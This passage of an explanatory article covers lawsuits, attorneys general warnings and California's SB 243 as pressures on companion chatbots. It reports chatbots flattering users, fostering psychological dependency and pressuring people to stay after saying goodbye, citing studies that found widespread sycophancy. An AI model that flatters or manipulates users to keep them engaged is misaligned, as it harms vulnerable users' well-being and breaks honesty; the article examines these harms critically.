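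Lawsuits can be much more expensive. Built In reported that Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, over the death of her son. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o was "designed to foster psychological dependency". This allegation concerns the product's design as well as particular replies. If courts accept such claims, companies will have a financial reason to examine what they train their models for.

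*AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into chatbots.

Business customers can also encourage restraint. An employer that buys a chatbot for its accountants wants the accounts done and gains nothing from longer conversations. An airline would soon get complaints if its chatbot confirmed flights it hadn't booked. This gives AI companies a good reason to value accuracy. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had business customers in 2025, when Cheng and colleagues found widespread flattery in tests that included models from all three companies.

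These pressures work best when someone can see the harm and trace it to the chatbot. If a chatbot tells someone they have nothing to apologise for, and they never apologise to their friend, they are unlikely to complain to the company. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on approval. Its proposal would address the incentive directly, but companies would first need a measure of well-being that users accept and that models can't learn to exploit. Many adults would also object to a company deciding what is good for them.

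### California's law on companion chatbots

A law can change the incentives for competing companies at the same time. Utah, New York and Maine were among the US states that passed or considered chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's SB 243 is among the broadest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* explains. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, even one that another company developed, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

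The law's main requirements concern what the chatbot says and what users are told:

- **Disclosure:** An operator must tell people that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was a person.
- **Suicide and self-harm:** An operator must have a protocol for these conversations, including referrals to crisis services.
- **Minors:** The chatbot must remind them to take a break after every three hours of continuous use. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct.
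- **Reports:** From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals and safety protocols.

The break reminder is the closest the law comes to regulating how much people use a chatbot, but it is a weak control. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours before school and two hours after would never see the reminder. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

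As introduced in January 2025, Senator Steve Padilla's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required regular outside audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

The rule on encouraging use would have come much closer to what companies optimise. It would also have been hard to apply, since a language tutor that reminds someone to practise is encouraging them to use it more. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the judge refused to order changes to the goals of Meta's algorithms, partly because he found the state's requests too vague. A narrower rule might be easier to enforce, such as one forbidding a companion chatbot to pressure or tempt someone to stay after they have said goodbye. De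 Freitas and colleagues' audit suggests that a regulator could check compliance by saying goodbye to each app 200 times and reading the replies.

SB 243 relies heavily on private lawsuits. According to the law firm ZwillGen, people injured by a violation can seek a court order to stop it and claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law requires no audits, and the first annual reports aren't due until July 2027, so the state had little routine information in 2026 about whether operators were complying. A missing break reminder is fairly easy to prove, but someone who had become dependent on a chatbot would have a harder case, because they would need to show that the operator broke one of the law's specific rules. A chatbot that tells a lonely adult "I exist solely for you" probably breaks none of them, as long as he knows it is AI.
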